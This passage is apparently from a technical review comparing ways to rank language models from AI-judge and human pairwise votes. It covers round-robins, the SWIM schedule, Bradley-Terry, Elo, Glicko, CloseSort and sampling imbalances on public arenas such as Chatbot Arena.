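The round-robin corrected five pairs without the length correction and four with it. The length correction fixed 17 or 18, depending on the format, so correcting for one known bias of the judge fixed about four times as many pairs as changing the format. Part of that larger gain is expected, because the Chatbot Arena ranking had also been adjusted for style.

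The improvement probably comes from comparing each model with more opponents, not from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the same order as average win rates in a balanced round-robin. A round-robin among 20 models compares 190 pairs, while a fixed baseline compares 19, so the judge made ten times as many comparisons. The extra comparisons reduce both sampling error and the influence of any one baseline, and the experiment can't separate these effects. A fairer test would give the fixed baseline ten times as many prompts.

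Changing how the judge's preferences entered the model also made little difference. Xu and colleagues tried using the judge's probabilities directly, converting them to wins and losses, and counting near-even results as ties. Without length correction, the three versions reversed 30, 32 and 31 pairs.

A model's average win rate in a round-robin is the average of its scores against every possible baseline. Averaging makes the order less dependent on any one model, but as with any Borda ranking, the order still depends on which models take part. In the three-model example, B comes first, with a total of 113% to A's 112%.

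### SWIM, a cheaper schedule

A round-robin becomes expensive as a leaderboard grows, because each new model has to meet all the existing ones. Xu and colleagues' cheaper alternative, Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), adds models one at a time:

1. The new model meets a randomly chosen model that already has a rating, on every prompt.
2. A program refits the Bradley-Terry ratings.
3. The new model meets whichever remaining opponent has the closest rating to its own.
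4. The program repeats the last two steps until the new model has met about log₂ M opponents, where M is the number of models already on the leaderboard.

This resembles a binary search, in which each result narrows down where the new model belongs. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 100 takes seven opponents instead of 100. Building a leaderboard of 20 from scratch takes 65 pairs, compared with 190 for a round-robin and 19 for a fixed baseline.

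Xu and colleagues tested SWIM on random subsets of their 20 models, with 2,000 trials for each subset size. Its agreement with Chatbot Arena was almost the same as the round-robin's and better than AlpacaEval's at every size. They ran this comparison only without length correction, so it isn't clear whether SWIM would keep its advantage over the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval, which is much stronger.

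SWIM also gives less weight than a round-robin to beating weak models by a wide margin, because most of a new model's opponents are close to it in strength. That is useful if the leaderboard is meant to separate similar models. But early results determine later opponents, so an unlucky first match can send a new model to the wrong part of the ranking and leave it few matches to recover.

### Where the rule makes little difference

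Gupta and Kumar applied five ranking rules to the same verdicts on eight summarization systems. The table shows how many of the 28 pairs of systems each rule ranked in the same order as human coherence ratings.

| Rule | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen-2.5-72B | Mistral-Small-3.1 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, Bradley-Terry or Copeland | 22 | 23 | 15 | 24 |
| Schulze or Kemeny | 23 | 23 | 15 | 23 |

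Changing the rule changed agreement by at most one pair, while changing the judge changed it by up to nine. To rank these systems more accurately, a developer would do better to replace Mistral than the rule.

The five rules are less independent than they look, since win rate and Bradley-Terry, for example, must give the same order here. The experiment also covers only one criterion and few cycles. Two rankings can also differ even when they agree with people on the same number of pairs.

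Pokharel and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry, Borda and Rank Centrality (a rule similar to winner stays on) in simulated tournaments among 50 candidates. The three rules were almost equally accurate at every level of consistency, and their rankings were almost equally stable from one run to the next. The researchers conclude that the quality of the comparisons matters more than the choice of rule.

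That conclusion is plausible, but the simulation is a weak test of it. The candidates had a true order, and all the cycles came from random errors. Every pair had exactly one verdict, so Bradley-Terry and Borda had to produce the same ranking. The simulation therefore only compared those two methods with Rank Centrality, on data that fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. The result doesn't show what happens when the judge's preferences are themselves cyclic.

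A contest among AI agents gave a similar result, at least for the top places. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 25 teams submitted agents for simulated negotiations and other social situations. The paper ranks the agents with Elo, Copeland, ranked pairs and a repeated form of the maximal lottery. The same three agents were strongest under all four methods.

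The rankings came from the agents' scores in the simulations, not from an AI judge's verdicts, so this is only indirect evidence about judges. Agreement on the top three is also more likely when the leaders are well ahead. Smith and colleagues note that Elo rankings can be unstable when differences are small, and many of their agents were only slightly better than the baseline agent.

### Where the rule changes the ranking

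Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Unraveled*, found larger differences when they applied several rating methods to the same human votes. Besides Elo, Bradley-Terry and simple win rates, they tested two other methods:

- **Glicko** extends Elo by recording how uncertain each rating is. A model with few matches has an uncertain rating, so its rating moves further after each result.
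- **A Markov chain** imagines someone walking from model to model. At each match, the walker goes to the winner with a probability of 80% and to the loser otherwise. Models are ranked by how often the walker visits them.

One dataset came from SLAM, an evaluation tool, and had 2,858 matches balanced among 11 models, with 501 to 529 per model. The other came from Chatbot Arena and had 244,978 matches among 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 per model. The table shows Spearman's correlation between the rankings from each pair of methods.

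| Methods compared | SLAM, balanced | Chatbot Arena, uneven |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry and win rate | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Bradley-Terry and Elo | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Bradley-Terry and Glicko | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Bradley-Terry and Markov chain | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Elo and Markov chain | 0.89 | 0.74 |

With 11 models, a correlation of 0.99 means that one pair of neighbours swaps places between the two rankings. With 57 models, a correlation of 0.81 means that a model typically moves about ten places. A choice of method that barely matters on balanced data can therefore substantially change a leaderboard built on uneven data.

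Cycles are probably not the main reason the order changes with the format, since Daynauth and colleagues found no statistically significant inconsistency in either dataset. Uneven schedules can change the order even without cycles. For example, a simple win rate overrates a model that has mostly faced weak opponents, while Bradley-Terry is designed to correct for opponents' strength.

Elo's rankings differed most from those of the other methods on the balanced data, which suggests that its updating procedure caused the difference. Its rankings were sensitive to the step size, K, and remained unstable even after the researchers averaged over more than 1,000 random orderings of the matches. The researchers advise against using Elo to rank language models, but this applies to ratings updated match by match, not to those fitted to all the results at once.

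The best ranking method depended on the measure. On Chatbot Arena, Bradley-Terry most often kept three models in order when the first had beaten the second and the second had beaten the third. It did so in 77% of cases, compared with 68% for Elo and 57% for Glicko. But Elo was best at predicting how many matches each model would win in a held-out quarter of the data, scoring 0.90 out of 1, compared with 0.88 for Glicko and 0.82 for Bradley-Terry.

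Daynauth and colleagues attribute the low Bradley-Terry score to the method overestimating models that win very often, such as GPT-4-Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. That is surprising, because a fitted Bradley-Terry model reproduces each model's total wins in the data used to fit it. With so many matches, the held-out results should have been similar. How the researchers handled ties or calculated the score may explain the low score better than Bradley-Terry itself does. Their advice to use Glicko for large, uneven datasets therefore needs further testing.

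### CloseSort on a judge's scores

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about cycles, from 3,600 sets of pooled votes on seven systems and five questions. In sets with a cycle, CloseSort's average regret (its shortfall from the order that best fits the votes) was 44% lower than Borda's. The table shows how much lower CloseSort's regret was than each other rule's, so a negative number means the other rule did better.

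| Rule | 1,249 sets with a cycle | 2,351 sets without one | All sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.043 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| Rank Centrality | 0.037 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.033 | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| Schulze | 0.041 | −0.017 | 0.003 |
| Copeland | 0.016 | −0.010 | −0.001 |

Across all the sets, Copeland did slightly better than CloseSort. Without a cycle, there is normally an order that agrees with every majority verdict, and Copeland and Schulze tend to find it. CloseSort can miss it because it first replaces the votes with a simpler model. CloseSort helps when there is a cycle, and a developer can check for one before choosing the rule.

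The 44% reduction is also small in absolute terms. Liu and colleagues weight each pair of systems by how one-sided its votes are. On sets with a cycle, the weight that Borda's rankings contradicted exceeded the unavoidable minimum by about 4.9% of the total, compared with about 2.8% for CloseSort. Seven systems form 21 pairs, so the difference is about half the weight of an average pair.

Regret measures how closely a ranking fits the judge's verdicts, including any bias in them, rather than how good the systems are. The researchers also calculated regret on the same five questions that produced the ranking. With so few questions, many of the votes may depend on which questions were chosen, so a rule that follows those votes closely could do worse on another five. Using hundreds of questions would reduce this problem, but would probably also leave fewer cycles for CloseSort to resolve.

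### Who meets whom on a public arena

Public arenas have both problems, because their schedules are uneven and their operators keep adding and removing models. If the models' strengths fit a single scale, an uneven schedule makes some ratings less precise but doesn't bias them. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan proved that when the strengths don't fit a single scale, the schedule affects the ratings even with unlimited votes.

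A small imbalance in how often pairs of models meet can change the order. In the three-model example, B narrowly leads A when all pairs meet equally often, but A takes the lead in the fitted ratings if A and B meet more than 1.25 times as often as each meets C.

Operators can learn more from a limited number of votes by comparing some pairs of models more often than others. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, described a sampling rule that favours the pairs for which another vote would reduce uncertainty most. But if preferences don't fit a single scale, this rule gives some pairs more influence on the final order than others.

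*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), found that the imbalance on Chatbot Arena also favoured some companies. The arena sampled proprietary models more often than open ones and removed fewer of them. The paper estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. More matches make a model's rating more precise and give its developer more data on what voters like.

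The same paper found that some companies could test several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 versions were equally good, the highest of their ratings would be about two standard errors too high on average. Publishing only the best result can therefore move a model up the leaderboard even when there are no preference cycles and the ranking rule stays the same.

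An uneven schedule is easier to avoid with an AI judge than with human voters. People choose when to visit an arena and how many votes to cast, but a developer can have an AI judge compare any missing pair on the same prompts. If a full round-robin is too expensive, the developer can run one among only the leading models, whose order is most likely to depend on which pairs have been compared.
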